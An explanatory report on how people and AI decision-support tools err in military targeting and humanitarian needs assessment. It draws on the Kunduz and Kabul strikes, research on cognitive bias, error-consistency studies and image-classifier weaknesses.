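# Human error and AI error in military and humanitarian decisions, and how hybrid teams can reduce them

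## The decisions, the teams and the kinds of error

Armed forces and humanitarian organisations increasingly rely on artificial intelligence (AI) when they decide which sites to strike, which reports to believe and where to send aid. Most of this AI is decision-support software, which sorts data, ranks options or recommends a course of action but leaves the decision to a person. Stewart and Hinds (2023), in *Algorithms of war*, a post for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), note that such systems often strongly influence the decision. A hybrid team is one or more people and one or more AI systems working on the same decision. Both people and AI make mistakes, and how well the team performs depends on whether those mistakes coincide and on how each uses the other's output.

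When a file lists a building abroad as a barracks, a reviewer at a US military headquarters has to establish whether it still is one. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), the reviewer checks that the written description is current and accurate. Staff recheck the annotated images in the file every five years in ordinary planning, and in a crisis as quickly as they can before operations begin. If the material is still accurate, they add a "revalidated" date and keep the original production date. A building can change hands between five-year checks. According to The New Indian Express article *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, a US strike in February 2026 hit an elementary school at Minab in southern Iran, on a site that American databases still listed as military.

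On the morning after an earthquake, an analyst in a relief office has to write a situation report, the regular bulletin that tells aid organisations what has happened and what people need. The analyst works from volunteers' messages, officials' phone calls and a satellite map of the damage. Two accounts of a collapsed clinic may describe the same clinic. A valley that has sent no reports may be unharmed, or it may have lost its road and its phone mast. Little of this doubt shows in the finished report, which consists largely of dated, sourced counts. The UN's humanitarian coordination office, OCHA, uses this form in its bulletins on Gaza. Its *Humanitarian Situation Report* (2026) of 26 November gives 692 suspected meningitis cases between 1 October and 23 November and attributes the figure to the World Health Organization.

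### The targeting cycle

In targeting, a military selects targets and matches a response to each. *Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) describes a cycle of six phases that begins with the commander's objectives and ends with an assessment of the results. The execution phase contains six faster steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Five stages are enough to trace an error through the process. Staff find a possible target, identify it, obtain approval, strike it and assess the damage.

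The time targeting takes varies a great deal. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* distinguishes deliberate targeting, which leaves time to put a target into a plan, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that staff identify too late for the plan. Identifying targets also involves guesswork, because an image shows a building's shape but usually not its function. Working out the function "can often entail speculation", according to the same publication.

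Two checks come between identification and approval. The first is vetting, in which intelligence agencies examine a target's identification, location and function, among other things, then vote and advise on it, according to Joint Staff slides in a court filing. The second is validation, in which a board or similar body checks that the target fits the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when forces may fire). Every candidate target goes through validation, but vetting is optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation or of dual civilian and military use, reasoning that vetting every target would strain the agencies and leave too little attention for the riskiest cases.

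That is a reasonable way to ration scarce analysts, but the commander has to suspect that a file is wrong before asking the people best placed to find out. Validation is a poor substitute, because if the file labels a building a barracks, the board will assess whether it is legal to strike a barracks. Schools and hospitals belong on a separate no-strike list, but somebody has to identify them as such before they can be added.

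AI has entered nearly every stage. To find targets, the US military uses the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps. The government owns the platform and Palantir develops it. Defense Department officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of the 2026 campaign (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). At the identification stage, Maven picks out objects and assigns confidence scores to potential targets. Once staff confirm a target, it suggests weapons and ranks courses of action (NDTV, *War In The Time Of AI*). The Pentagon's chief AI officer has demonstrated how Maven then moves a candidate target into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider, a step that used to involve eight or nine separate systems (Lyngaas, CNN, *The Pentagon keeps promising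 to follow the law when using AI*).

There is less public evidence on the last two stages. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional attack based on technology that the group says militaries already use. The attack involves AI in both stages. Software on a drone classifies people by size and gait before the strike, and further AI helps with the assessment afterwards. According to a Bloomberg source cited in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Palantir built AI tools after Minab that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies a human review may have missed.

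### The humanitarian cycle

Relief work has a comparable sequence. Organisations collect reports and images, verify and analyse them, and allocate staff and supplies. The main difference is the approval stage. A commander must approve a strike, whereas dozens of relief organisations may read the same analysis and decide separately what to send.

Damage mapping is the clearest current use of AI here. After earthquakes in Venezuela in June 2026, Catholic Relief Services and its local partner Caritas Venezuela used maps from Microsoft's HASTE system to identify the worst-hit areas and set priorities, according to a Microsoft report relayed in Ya Libnan's *When disaster strikes, AI helps rescuers find where help is needed most* (2026). An operator labels examples of damage in satellite or aerial images and trains a model for that one disaster. The model then estimates damage over a larger area,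 and the operator reviews the estimates. AI therefore does part of the collecting and much of the first analysis, and its output informs allocation.

People still do most of the verification. Microsoft's documentation describes the maps as preliminary signals that need human validation, and no overhead image can show whether someone is alive under the rubble. In Venezuela, OCHA shared the analysis across its network so that organisations could work from the same information, but a mistake on a shared map reaches every organisation that uses it.

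Other tools are used at the same stages. The World Food Programme developed SKAI with Google Research to assess disaster damage and used it after the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye and Syria. GANNET is an AI system built for humanitarian analysis. Military staffs write situation reports too, and Terrill notes that the US Marines have replaced their manual process for filing them with a Maven application. Lack of money is one reason to expect wider use of AI. In *How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis*, the International Rescue Committee reports using AI across 20 projects at a time when crises affect nearly 240 million people and global aid is falling.

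### Misses, false alarms and base rates

A miss is a failure to detect the thing being searched for, and a false alarm is a report of it when it is not there. Both terms depend on what the search is for, which causes confusion in targeting. If the search is for military sites, a school taken for a barracks is a false alarm. But the reviewer with the file is searching for sites that have stopped being military, so for that reviewer the same school is a miss.

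| Decision | What the team is looking for | Miss | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this listed site still military? | A site that has become civilian | A school stays on the target list as a barracks | A working barracks comes off the list |
| Is this object on the radar an attack? | An incoming missile | A real attack goes unanswered | The defenders fire at a friendly aircraft |
| Does this village need help? | A community in need | The village gets no place on the aid list | Supplies go to a village that could have managed |

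The errors in each row differ greatly in the harm they do, and the imbalance varies from row to row. A strike on a school kills children, and no later correction can undo that. It can also harm the side that fired. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes a warning in the Pentagon's targeting manual that careless target development can have "negative strategic repercussions". A barracks wrongly taken off the list goes on serving the enemy, which may also lead to deaths, but staff can put it back the next week.

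In air defence, neither kind of error is safe. Ignoring a real missile can kill the people under it, and firing at a friendly aircraft mistaken for a missile can kill its crew. Stewart and Hinds recall that in 2003 the US Patriot system fired twice at coalition aircraft after misclassifying them as attacking missiles.

The omission of a village is harder to notice, because people who are not on a list are poorly placed to complain about it. False alarms do little harm when warehouses are full, but warehouses seldom are. In Gaza in October 2026, available supplies could give partial help to only 18 per cent (about 53,000) of the 294,250 families who needed shelter assistance for the rainy season, according to OCHA's *Humanitarian Situation Report* (15 October 2026). In such a shortage, a false alarm also causes a miss, because each tent given to a family that doesn't need it leaves another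 family without one.

Because the two kinds of error cause different harm, somebody has to choose which to risk more often. In the Airwars story, an algorithm scores residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy army and classifies everyone who scores 7 or above as a member. A man called Christo scores 7. If the military raised the threshold to 8, he would drop off the list, but so would any real fighters who scored 7. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, so reducing both false alarms and misses requires better data, a better model or a better team.

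The base rate is the share of all cases in which the thing looked for is present, and it has a larger effect than most people expect. In an invented example, a target list holds 1,000 sites, of which 20 have become civilian, a base rate of 2 per cent. A checker, human or machine, catches 90 per cent of the changed sites, so it finds 18 and misses two. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 980, which is 49 sites that are still military. Only 18 of its 67 flags, or about one in four, are right.

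Now suppose 200 of the 1,000 sites have changed. The same checker finds 180, misses 20 and raises 40 false alarms, so about four in five of its flags are right, even though the checker itself has not improved. This matters whenever an agency tests a tool in one place and uses it in another, for example testing it on a list that staff updated last month and then using it on one that nobody has touched for a decade.

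Base rates also distort the most natural measure of performance, the overall share of correct answers. On the first list, a checker that never flags anything classifies 980 of the 1,000 sites correctly, or 98 per cent, but leaves all 20 civilian sites open to attack. A team's combined error rate, the share of cases in which its final decision is wrong, is therefore useful only alongside separate counts of misses and false alarms.

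### Three roles for the person

"A human decides" can describe very different jobs. In one, the person decides with advice. For example, the earthquake analyst reads the damage map as one of several sources, alongside field reports, then forms a view and writes it down.

In another arrangement, the machine recommends an answer and a person accepts it, rejects it or refers it to a superior. In NDTV's description, Maven ranks the options and a human either orders the strike or seeks further approval.

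In other cases, the person supervises a system that acts unless stopped. Automated air defences come closest to this. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, in War on the Rocks, points out that they complete engagements without human intervention, but only within narrow limits that people set beforehand. Such a system does more than support decisions, but the operator and the machine are still a hybrid team.

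In practice, these jobs differ in what happens when the person does nothing. An analyst who does nothing produces no report, and a commander who never answers a recommendation orders no strike. When the supervisor of an automatic defence does nothing, the system fires. A distracted supervisor therefore lets the system fire on false alarms, while an approver who fails to respond blocks the machine's correct recommendations as well as the wrong ones.

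An approver can also become something close to a supervisor without any change in the rules. The analyst in the Airwars story has three minutes to review the evidence against Christo, skips part of it and confirms the score. This is a fair worry given real workloads. Lyngaas reports that retired general Michael Kurilla, who oversaw the US bombing campaign against Iran in 2025, says his command built a system that could handle over a thousand targets every 24 hours. That averages one target every 86 seconds. Many people work in parallel, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a given file, but it helps in estimating how many reviewers a careful check would need.

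Official language does not specify which job a person is doing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate that "humans make decisions". A 2023 Pentagon directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. The ICRC says in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* that AI tools should augment human decision-makers, not replace them. A commander who studied a file for a day and one who pressed a key after ten seconds could both claim to meet that standard.

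### Complementarity

A stricter test is complementarity, which a hybrid team achieves when its results are better than its best member's would be alone. Suppose that on 100 sites a reviewer working alone gets ten wrong and the software alone gets eight wrong. The team has to get fewer than eight wrong. If it gets nine wrong, a vendor could truthfully advertise an improvement over the reviewer alone, even though involving the reviewer has made the software's answers slightly worse.

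Whether a team can pass the test depends heavily on whether the person and the machine make mistakes on the same sites, since neither can correct a mistake that both make. Failing the test does not by itself justify removing the person. Law and ethics may require a human decision regardless of the error count, in which case the sensible response is to redesign the team. Evaluators also need to apply the test separately to misses and false alarms, because a team that halves its misses by doubling its false alarms may be very useful for finding cut-off villages but disastrous for choosing targets.

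Much of the published case for these tools rests on speed, which is a different matter from accuracy. The World Food Programme says SKAI delivers assessments 13 times faster than manual methods and at 77 per cent lower cost, according to Ya Libnan. The Pentagon's figures for Maven are counts of targets and pages of text. Faster answers can save lives after an earthquake. But if a team works 13 times faster at the same error rate and uses the time saved to handle more cases, it also makes 13 times as many mistakes.

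## How people err in conflict and crisis

Soldiers and aid workers made errors before they had AI to advise them, and they bring the habits behind those errors to hybrid teams. Psychologists distinguish three types of error. In a slip, someone carries out a sound plan wrongly, for example by swapping two digits when typing a coordinate. In a lapse, they forget a step. In a mistake, they do what they meant to do but have misunderstood the situation. Mistakes are the hardest to catch because nothing feels wrong to the person making one.

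*A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that human failure causes 50 to 90 per cent of accidents in safety-critical fields, depending on the industry. It also warns that the label "human error" tends to hide the equipment and procedures that lead people to make mistakes. The US strike on a hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, illustrates both human failure and the problems with equipment and procedures behind it.

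### The Kunduz hospital, October 2015

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship fired 211 rounds at a trauma hospital run by Doctors Without Borders (Médecins Sans Frontières, MSF). The crew believed they were firing at a Taliban-held compound. *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (U.S. Forces-Afghanistan, 2016) reconstructs the night from cockpit recordings, sensor video and interviews, and counts at least 30 dead. Doctors Without Borders (2016) puts the toll at 42, including 14 of its staff.

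The hospital had been on the US no-strike list for almost a year, and at least 35 people had received its coordinates by email before the attack, but the gunship's crew had none of this information. They took off 69 minutes early because troops on the ground needed help, so they missed the usual briefing and carried no charts of protected sites. An officer emailed updated charts to the aircraft, but its data link failed before the charts arrived. Nobody checked that the crew had received them or tried to pass the information by radio.

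The intended target was an office of the Afghan intelligence service, which Afghan special forces planned to raid. The American ground commander passed its coordinates to the gunship through a controller, the soldier who directs aircraft by radio. The crew were circling at a distance to avoid a threat from the ground, which made their sensors less accurate, and the coordinates led them to the middle of a field. They inferred that the target was the nearest large compound, about 300 metres away, which was the hospital.

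The crew asked for confirmation, and the controller gave it 15 seconds later. But neither he nor the commander could see the building, and they never told the crew that they were relying on descriptions from Afghan colleagues. The crew never sent the coordinates of the compound they were watching, which could have revealed the mix-up. When they reported nine people there, the controller immediately declared all nine hostile, based on an unverified claim of Taliban control that was about a different building.

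The best chance to prevent the strike came when the aircraft moved directly overhead, where its sensors were more accurate. A sensor operator tried the coordinates again, and this time they led to the right building. He told the crew and asked them to be completely sure before declaring anyone hostile. The navigator answered "Copy", but then gave the controller the earlier, less accurate reading, that the coordinates led to an open field.

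From then on the crew relied on a verbal description of a compound with an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. Walls and multiple buildings are common in Afghan towns. The gate was more specific, but the hospital had a covered gate on its north side and the real target didn't. One crew member later wrote that they had known "with 100% certainty" that they had the right compound.

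The last checks failed too. The ground commander said he believed enemy fire had pinned down the Afghan convoy near its target, but the convoy was about nine kilometres away and not under fire, as the crew could see. One minute before the gunship fired, an officer on board radioed the coordinates to headquarters, where nobody acknowledged or plotted them. The crew had watched the hospital for 68 minutes without seeing a hostile act.

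MSF began calling US officers at 02:19, eleven minutes into the attack. Headquarters still assumed the target was somewhere else and asked the crew whether they had hit the hospital "to the south". The firing stopped at 02:38.

Campbell (2015), the US commander in Afghanistan at the time, called the strike an avoidable accident "caused primarily by human error" in *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation*. Human error did contribute, but the planning process also didn't require anyone to consult the no-strike list. The investigators concluded that the ground commander had willfully broken the rules of engagement by ordering an offensive strike under self-defence authority, and they found his account implausible. Part of the failure was therefore misconduct, which training in cognitive bias would not prevent. A map of protected sites on board the aircraft might still have prevented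 the strike, whatever the commander's reasons. The military disciplined 16 service members, according to Garamone (2016) in *Centcom Commander*.

### Lost information, fatigue and groupthink

Information gets lost in a chain of handovers between teams when people pass on a conclusion without saying where it came from, and everybody assumes that somebody else has seen the evidence. At Kunduz, the target description went from an Afghan officer through an interpreter to the ground commander, then to the controller, the navigator and the rest of the crew. If each of five handovers had a 90 per cent chance (an invented figure) of preserving the warning "we cannot see this building", the warning would survive the whole chain only 59 per cent of the time. The Kunduz evidence for this mechanism is very strong because the recordings show what people told each other and what they left out.

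People who are tired after long periods awake or under strain react more slowly and find it harder to keep track of a changing situation. The American troops in Kunduz had been fighting with little rest for almost four days, and the official summary, as quoted in Gawker's *U.S. Military Attributes Doctors Without Borders Hospital Bombing to “Fog of War”*, lists "fatigue and high operational tempo" among the causes. It is impossible to say how much fatigue contributed. In a 1997 experiment, Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid tested hand-eye coordination by having people track a moving dot. After 17 hours awake, people did about as badly as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 per cent. The impairment is real, but this task is very different from deciding whether a building is a hospital.

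Groupthink is the tendency of a close-knit group to value agreement over getting the answer right. The psychologist Irving Janis, who popularised the term in 1972, thought it most likely when the group is under stress and its leader has already signalled a preference. Members keep their doubts to themselves, and others take their silence for agreement. Janis relied mainly on histories of political decisions such as the Bay of Pigs invasion, and later experiments have given his theory mixed support.

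Kunduz doesn't fit Janis's description of groupthink well. The sensor operator voiced his doubts several times, including a complaint that the controller was being "very vague". His colleagues heard him but carried on. Encouraging people to speak up wouldn't have been enough. The crew also needed a rule to halt the attack until somebody resolved any mismatch between the coordinates and the target.

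### The Kabul car, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul. Seven were children, the youngest aged two, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 US troops and scores of Afghans. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) reports that officials had intelligence that another attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla. Analysts then saw a white Corolla stop at what they believed was an Islamic State compound.

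The Americans knew the make and colour of the car. They believed that the compound belonged to Islamic State, and inferred from this that the Corolla was the bomber's. The driver was Zamarai Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* (Roque) reports that a strike cell in Qatar wrongly identified him as a threat and followed him. The surveillance lasted eight hours, according to The Intercept (2021). During that time the Americans mistook water containers in his car for explosives, Truthout reports.

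The check for civilians also failed. A later review found evidence of children at the site two minutes before launch, which the strike team had missed (Kaufman and Liebermann, *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*). Truthout reports that military analysts had concluded within three hours of the strike that at least three children were dead, while officials were telling the public that there were "no indications" of civilian harm. The Pentagon admitted on 17 September that the strike had killed only civilians (Associated Press, *Pentagon admits to civilian deaths in Kabul strike*, 2021).

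Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, blamed execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits an existing belief and to read ambiguous evidence as support for it. An early, specific suspicion typically triggers it. The description "a white Corolla" was specific but not very informative, because Corollas are very common in Kabul. A sign of the bias is that people treat every new observation as further support for their suspicion.

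An observation supports a suspicion only if it is more likely when the suspicion is true than when it is false. Suppose analysts start with a 1 per cent chance that a driver is a bomber. They then see him load heavy containers, which 80 per cent of bombers might do, but so might 40 per cent of innocent drivers on delivery runs. That doubles the odds from 1:99 to 2:99, or about 2 per cent. Even four independent observations of this strength raise the chance to only about 14 per cent. An analyst who asks only whether a bomber would do this, and not who else would, will feel far more certain than that.

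Said also stressed time pressure, which comes from a deadline or an approaching threat. People in a hurry tend to consider fewer explanations and settle for the first that seems good enough. Said told reporters that he had weeks to go through data the team had to digest in hours, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. That defence is fair only up to a point, because eight hours is long enough to ask who else might be driving the car. The team seems to have used the extra time to gather more ambiguous observations without testing its original assumption, much as happened during the 68 minutes over Kunduz.

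The public evidence on Kabul is thinner than on Kunduz. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that Said's review drew on interviews with 29 people, but the full report is classified. A lawsuit later produced 66 partly redacted pages of a separate, unfinished military investigation, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2021) called the official summary opaque and criticised the decision to hold nobody accountable. Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, and Said recommended procedures to reduce it. The explanation also suits the military, because it places the fault in how people think rather than in their choices.

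### Overlooking what is rare

People are also more likely to miss things they rarely see. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Searchers who almost never find anything learn to expect nothing, so they give up sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a find. They also raise fewer false alarms, which can make them look more careful.

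Some of these misses come from haste. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff showed that much of the effect disappeared when volunteers could correct their last answer. But Wolfe's group found that it persisted in harder searches. It also affects professionals. In a study published in 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 breast cancer cases into a hospital's ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of them. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

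This is strong evidence for screening images, but applying it to target files is an extrapolation. In the earlier example of 1,000 listed sites, the checker missed two of the 20 that had become civilian. If the rarity of such sites raised the miss rate from 10 to 30 per cent, the checker would miss six. An agency that tests its reviewers on a practice set full of changed sites could easily overestimate how many they will catch in a real file.

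### How often misidentification is the cause

Kunduz and Kabul are single cases, and investigators study the worst cases most closely. In December 2021 *The New York Times* examined more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties from the air war in Iraq and Syria. The military found that misidentification played a part in only 4 per cent of cases. The newspaper also visited more than 100 casualty sites and interviewed survivors. It judged misidentification a major factor in 17 per cent of the incidents at those sites, and these incidents accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries there.

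The two percentages differ partly because the methods differed. A military file often records only what the drone's camera showed, whereas a reporter on the ground can ask who lived in the house. The visited sites weren't a random sample, so 17 per cent is not a reliable rate for the whole war. Still, it makes sense that misidentification accounts for a larger share of casualties than of incidents. A crew that mistakes a family home for an enemy base doesn't expect civilians inside and has little reason to wait until the house is empty. Better identification might not have prevented many of the remaining incidents, because the target may have been correct but civilians were nearby. Preventing those deaths requires a different kind of check.

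### Errors in judging need

Relief organisations make similar errors, though the results are less visible. The first is anchoring, in which people stay too close to an initial number. In a classic experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of UN members were African countries. The median answer was 25 per cent among people who saw 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65, even though the wheel had nothing to do with the question. An early estimate after a disaster has some connection to reality, which makes it harder to ignore. The laboratory evidence for anchoring is very good, but it is less clear how far anchoring distorts needs assessments, because later estimates may also stay close to the first one when the first one was right.

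Another error comes from assessing only the places that teams can reach. The development scholar Robert Chambers complained in 1983 that visiting officials saw villages near tarmac roads, often in the dry season, and missed much of the worst poverty. War and floods make this worse. Suppose teams can reach 60 of 100 equally large villages and find that 30 per cent of households there need food. In the 40 villages that are cut off, 70 per cent do. The overall figure is 46 per cent, but the teams will report 30 per cent. Surveying twice as many households in the reachable villages won't help, because the sample will still leave out the villages that are cut off.

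The third problem is political. Governments may want a high figure to attract aid or a low one to avoid embarrassment, and donors have budgets to protect. Daniel Maxwell and Peter Hailey, who studied famine analysis in six countries, including South Sudan and Yemen, found that authorities restricted data collection and put pressure on the analysis.

Haiti shows how large the disagreements can become. After the 2010 earthquake, the government put the death toll at 316,000. A draft report commissioned by the US Agency for International Development in 2011 put it between 46,000 and 85,000. Estimates of how many people had moved into camps, which aid agencies use for planning, also differed. The UN and the International Organization for Migration said 1.5 million, while the draft said no more than 895,000. US officials said that the draft contained inconsistencies. The methods also differed,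 so these gaps don't prove that anyone manipulated the numbers. But when estimates are this far apart and everyone involved has a stake in the answer, an analyst should see how each side counted before using either figure.

### What people do well

People can notice that something doesn't fit without being told to look for it. The sensor operator over Kunduz questioned the location and the vagueness of the orders, and he was right about both. His doubts are on the recordings, but one case can't show how often people notice such problems. Investigators rarely examine strikes that somebody called off in time, so the successes are probably undercounted.

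People can also go back to a source and ask. This worked at Kunduz, though much too late. After MSF's call, a US officer rang the organisation back to compare coordinates and by 02:33 had established that the gunship was hitting the hospital. The crew's earlier questions had failed because the people they asked couldn't see the target either. Asking helps most when the person asked has independent knowledge, such as a doctor in the building or a resident of a village that has sent no reports. The evidence for this is good but comes from individual cases.

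Finally, people can refuse orders. In June 1999 the British general Mike Jackson refused an order from NATO's supreme commander, Wesley Clark, to block the runway at Pristina airport in Kosovo. Russian troops had already arrived there, and Jackson feared a clash with them. Such refusals are memorable partly because they are unusual. In Stanley Milgram's first published obedience experiment, 26 of 40 participants followed instructions to give what they believed were electric shocks, up to the maximum level. In a later version, two actors posing as fellow participants refused to go on, and only 4 of 40 real participants continued to the end. People may behave differently on a battlefield than in a laboratory, but the difference between the two experiments suggests that people are much more likely to refuse when a colleague has already done so.

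## How AI systems err on the same tasks

The sensor operator over Kunduz checked the coordinates against the building without being told to. Software can do this only if someone has built in the check. Without such a check, most AI systems produce an answer for whatever data they receive, including data unlike anything their developers worked with.

### From data to a most-likely answer

Developers build most of these systems with machine learning. They collect examples with known answers, such as aerial photographs that people have labelled "tank", "truck" or "bus". The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program runs each photograph through the function, compares the output with the label and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the developers stop the training and put the model to use. From then on,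 it applies the same arithmetic to every new photograph, and its parameters change only if the developers train it again.

In *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, Stadelmann compares this to fitting a curve through 11 points that lie roughly on a parabola. The curve follows the parabola well where the points are close together, but it can stray far from it in a wide gap between two points, where there is no data to constrain it. The curve still gives a value in the gap, with no sign that the value is a guess.

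A classifier sorts things into categories and gives its answer as probabilities. It typically computes a raw score for each category, raises the number *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score, and divides each result by the total so that the shares add up to 100 per cent. Suppose a classifier has only the categories tank, truck and bus, and gives them scores of 6, 2 and 1 (invented figures) for a photograph of a combine harvester. The formula then gives "tank" about 98 per cent. A harvester is none of the three, but the formula can only divide 100 per cent among the categories the developers chose.

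According to Stadelmann, this way of working explains why machine errors often look senseless to people. He describes a language model that was given an altered version of a well-known riddle. The question stated outright that the surgeon was the boy's father, then asked who the surgeon was to the boy. The model answered "the boy's mother". That is the correct answer to the usual riddle, which tests whether people assume that surgeons are men. The usual version is all over the internet, so "mother" is the most likely continuation of anything resembling it, regardless of how this particular question is worded. Someone who knows the training text can therefore easily explain the mistake.

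### Whether people and machines err on the same cases

Stadelmann infers that AI systems will make different errors from people, even where the systems are more accurate on average. If he is right, this difference should help hybrid teams. However, he bases his inference on how the systems work, and testing it requires comparing human and AI errors case by case.

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, made one with 90 people and 52 image models. People and models sorted the same pictures into 16 categories, such as chair, dog and airplane. The researchers had altered the pictures in 17 ways, for example by adding noise or reducing them to silhouettes. They then calculated error consistency, which is one measure of error correlation, or how far two parties tend to be wrong on the same cases:

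error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

"Agreement" here means that both are right or both are wrong. Suppose a person and a model each get 90 of 100 pictures right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 81 pictures and both wrong on one, so chance agreement is 0.82. If they agree on 92, their agreement is 0.10 above chance, out of a possible 0.18, so error consistency is 0.10 divided by 0.18, or about 0.56. A score of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they fall on the same pictures.

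People's errors matched other people's much more closely than they matched the models'. Lower accuracy doesn't explain this gap, since the best models equalled or beat people on most of the altered sets. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) later added margins of error to these results. The gap between people and models held up, but many of the reported differences between models did not. The models in the original study also tended to make the same mistakes, even when their designs were quite different, so a second classifier may be a poor check on the first.

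People and AI models can make different errors that are still related. In *LAION-C* (2025), a newer set of distorted pictures, error consistency between people and models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. Klein and colleagues interpret such a score, when both parties are equally accurate, as the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other to produce that much overlap. A score of 0.45 is what would result if the model copied nearly half of its answers from a person and worked out the rest independently. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 2021 data in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* and found that some distortions mislead people and models into choosing the same wrong label.

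These experiments support a weaker version of Stadelmann's claim, but their figures may not hold for intelligence work. In the 2021 study, each picture appeared for only a fifth of a second, whereas an analyst can study an image for an hour and ask for another one.

Some evidence on written material comes from medicine. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) compared physicians with language models at finding mistakes in clinical notes. The physicians consistently caught subtle breaks in cause and effect that the models often missed, such as a treatment that didn't fit earlier measurements of blood flow. But Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, call the difference between clinicians' errors and models' errors "plausible rather than guaranteed". They want each hospital to measure how much the two sets of errors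 overlap on its own cases before it adopts a tool. A military headquarters could do the same with old target files whose correct answers are now known.

### Image classifiers

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it meets in use. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. Software trained on images of Houston won't necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks very different.

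*A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* (2025) compared how accurately image networks and 63 people estimated values from charts. The networks were more accurate than the people except on charts outside the range of the networks' training data. The networks' errors grew with distance from that data, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.94. Researchers can measure this distance precisely for charts, but it is much harder to say how far a snow-covered town is from a training set of desert towns.

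The few military figures are older. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, against about 60 per cent for Maven, and that Maven's figure could fall below 30 per cent in snow. The software has presumably improved since then. Even at the time, a commander could have learned little from these figures about the risk of striking the wrong vehicle, because a single percentage doesn't separate misses from false alarms.

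Distribution shift is most dangerous when it comes with overconfidence, a calibration failure in which a model's stated confidence is higher than its accuracy. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program. Its developers had used images of a single missile seen at a slant, then tried the program on images of several missiles seen from almost directly above. Simpson said it was right about 25 per cent of the time, while its stated confidence was 90 per cent. He gave these round numbers in a talk, and they are not results from a published test. Still, an analyst who rechecked only the low-confidence results would have missed most of those errors.

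An adversary can also cause errors. Classifiers rely partly on patterns that people ignore, so an attacker can search for a change that alters the output but looks harmless to a person. In a 2018 experiment, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign in 85 per cent of video frames filmed from a moving car. The researchers knew exactly how their classifier worked, which an enemy usually wouldn't. But attacks designed for one model often work on others, as one might expect if models share so many errors.

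Very simple tricks can also deceive AI systems. One example, though only an anecdote, comes from Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. American engineers trained a robot's camera system to detect Marines by filming them walking around. Eight Marines then tried to reach the robot undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted, another dressed as a fir tree, and two hid under a cardboard box, which a human sentry would surely have noticed.

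Defences against deception can create other weaknesses. Some of the models that Geirhos and colleagues tested had gone through adversarial training, in which developers add deliberately deceptive images to the training data. Turning a picture by 90 degrees cut these models' accuracy by 50 per cent. That would be a serious problem in overhead imagery, where a building can face any direction.

### Data-fusion platforms

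Platforms such as Maven must work out which inputs concern the same person or place. This can go wrong even when every input is accurate. The software may merge the records of two men with similar names, attach an old description to a new image, or count one rumour repeated in three reports as three confirmations. A user who sees only the finished map cannot easily spot such errors.

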